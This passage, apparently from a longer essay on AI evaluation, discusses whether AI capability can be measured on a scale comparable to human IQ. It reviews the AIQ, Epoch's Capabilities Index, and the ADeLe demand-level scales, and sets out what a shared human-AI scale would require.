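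People could take the AIQ, but the researchers report no human scores on the new items, so a model's result can't be compared with human performance. The long sequences would mostly measure patience in people, who could compare a sequence on the page with the options digit by digit. The study also doesn't compare AIQ scores with any outcome outside the benchmark, so it is evidence of progress on these tasks but not of better performance elsewhere.

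### Epoch's capability index

A different approach combines existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies the idea of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. GPT-5 had a C of 2.65 and GPT-4o had 1.77. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula predicts a score of 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o.

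The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. The method can still compare an old model with a new one that was tested on none of the same benchmarks, because models in between were tested on both easy and hard ones. These overlaps serve as anchor items. If questions from the linking benchmarks leaked, the whole scale could shift, so *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar scale to track the price of AI, repeats its calculation with a new set of anchors.

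Epoch AI sets the scale of its published index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The choice of numbers is arbitrary, and 0 and 1 would have worked as well. Index values are not based on human scores, although they resemble IQs. Epoch calls them abstract numbers and publishes curves that convert them into expected benchmark scores. Every model's score can change when Epoch adds models or benchmarks, as the forum post *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* points out.

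The best evidence that the index predicts something comes from time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The fitted line implies that GPT-5 could handle tasks about 26 times as long as GPT-4o could.

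This is a real prediction of results from a different kind of test, but it is easier than it seems. Both measures rose steeply over the years in which the models were released, so release date would probably predict time horizons well too. The researchers also chose the held-back models at random, so they tested predictions only for models of the same generations, not for the next one. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks in a controlled setting, which makes them closer to work than an exam is, but they are still a test.

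Other AI benchmarks rank models similarly to the index. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of AI agents, and its ranking of 74 models correlated with Epoch's at 0.84. This evidence has the same weakness as the imaginary IntelliBench, because training compute could produce the correlation.

A single number also doesn't show specialisation, such as the Claude models' strength in programming. Ho and colleagues found that several of these models did worse than predicted on a benchmark with images, while Gemini models did better. A company that needs help with scanned invoices could choose the wrong model if it relied on the overall index.

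Placing people on the index is harder still. Its creators acknowledged in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that it had no human baseline. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human baselines, but then needed four scales because people and models have such different strengths. Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, cautions that an expert-level benchmark score doesn't mean a model can replace experts at work. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a computer science benchmark with an index adapted from Epoch's, compares every AI agent with a human solution but doesn't score the human solution, since it can't outperform itself.

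### Rating what each question demands

Both the AIQ and Epoch's index define a model's score partly by how other models perform. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by rating the questions. Their system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural sciences. It omits working memory and processing speed, which the researchers consider uninformative about AI systems.

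A written guide describes each level from 0 to 5 and above. For example, a question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away might need level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in arithmetic. Two further scales cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

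To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and find the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If each of the hardest questions appeared 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Testing other models wouldn't change its ability either.

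ADeLe can also predict which questions a model will get right, and it has undergone a stricter test of this than the AIQ or Epoch's index. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict success from a question's ratings. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would score 50%, and so would using the model's average accuracy, which gives every question the same chance. The programs averaged 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on unfamiliar tasks and 75% on benchmarks they had never seen. A language model trained on the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but much worse on new benchmarks.

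These predictions all go from one set of text questions to another, without tools or long projects. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which many later models have surpassed. On new benchmarks, the predictions lost the most accuracy for reasoning models. The battery has no questions rated above level 5, so it can only estimate the strongest models' abilities from their rare mistakes on questions that are too easy for them.

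ADeLe is a better starting point for including people, because a question's rating doesn't depend on who answers it. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* used 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test, to place 13- and 14-year-olds on seven groups of scales. It concluded that language models overtook a pupil at about the top 20% between mid-2023 and mid-2024. But this is an imaginary pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solved and fails all the others. Real pupils make careless mistakes on easy questions and sometimes solve hard ones, so their curves would look different.

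Romero and colleagues want to go further and tie each level to the whole world's population. If a share p of people can solve a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, one person in 10,000 can solve a level 4 question. With B = 3, one in 81 can. The choice of B therefore decides whether a model at level 4 is extraordinary or merely good, and the researchers estimate it separately for each scale.

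No test has been given to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers give a language model the success rate in a known group, such as pupils in one country, and ask it to estimate the rate for everyone. Language models have been poor at judging what people find hard, although here they start from real results. The researchers checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups, which is much easier than predicting everyone's results from a school test. According to the forum post, the extrapolation is too fragile to use for now.

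Two questions with the same rating, such as level 3 in reasoning, may also be equally hard for people while one is much harder for a model. Romero and colleagues reply that people's and models' errors correlate when researchers find a good measure of difficulty, as they have for addition and anagrams. They would have to test whether that holds across all 18 scales by comparing people's and models' answers to the same questions.

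### What a common scale would need

To build a scale on which a score of 120 means the same for an accountant and a language model, researchers would need a core of shared items that are equally hard for people and models of equal ability, and reasons beyond the scores themselves to trust those items. The content would have to be new to both groups, and the test conditions would have to match, including the format, the tools and access to earlier material. Researchers would also need large, varied samples of people and models, and some outcome outside the test. Google DeepMind's proposed protocol would provide new tasks, matched conditions and a human sample, but it doesn't by itself provide the rest.

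Not every use of a score needs all five:

| Requirement | Performance claim | Prediction claim | Same-trait claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared items that work the same way in both groups | The same items are enough, and only for comparisons with people | Only if the forecast relies on human data | Essential |
| Fresh content | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Matched conditions | For comparisons with people | Test conditions should match those of the job | Both groups must have to use the ability |
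| A sample of each group | People, for a percentile | Models with known outcomes | Both |
| An outside criterion | Not needed | Essential | Should relate to scores in the same way in both groups |

If a model will have a search tool at work, a test without one may predict its performance there poorly. But giving it the tool during the test may undermine the comparison between its knowledge and people's. Researchers may need two sets of scores from the same items, one with the tool and one without.

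The outside criterion is probably the hardest to arrange. In a hypothetical study, 300 accountants and 100 models take a test and then do the same bookkeeping, which examiners mark out of 100 without knowing who did it. If z is the test score in standard deviations above the accountants' mean, accountants average 60 + 5z on the bookkeeping and models average 40 + 15z. At z = 1, accountants average 65 and models 55. Both average 70 at z = 2, and at z = 3 accountants average 75 and models 85. The test predicts bookkeeping in both groups, but an employer who used the accountants' formula for models would overestimate their average marks below z = 2 and underestimate them above it.

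If the two lines coincided, the employer could treat equal scores alike, at least for this job. Showing that the test measures the same trait in both groups would still require separate evidence.

An employer with one job to fill can avoid most of this work. For example, a firm could test a model on 200 of its own past invoices, with the tools the model would have in use. This requires no norm group or theory of intelligence. If the model handles 90% of the invoices correctly, the margin of error for similar invoices is about four percentage points. Because the test measures performance on nearly the same task as the job, the result is more useful to this employer than an IQ score of 136.
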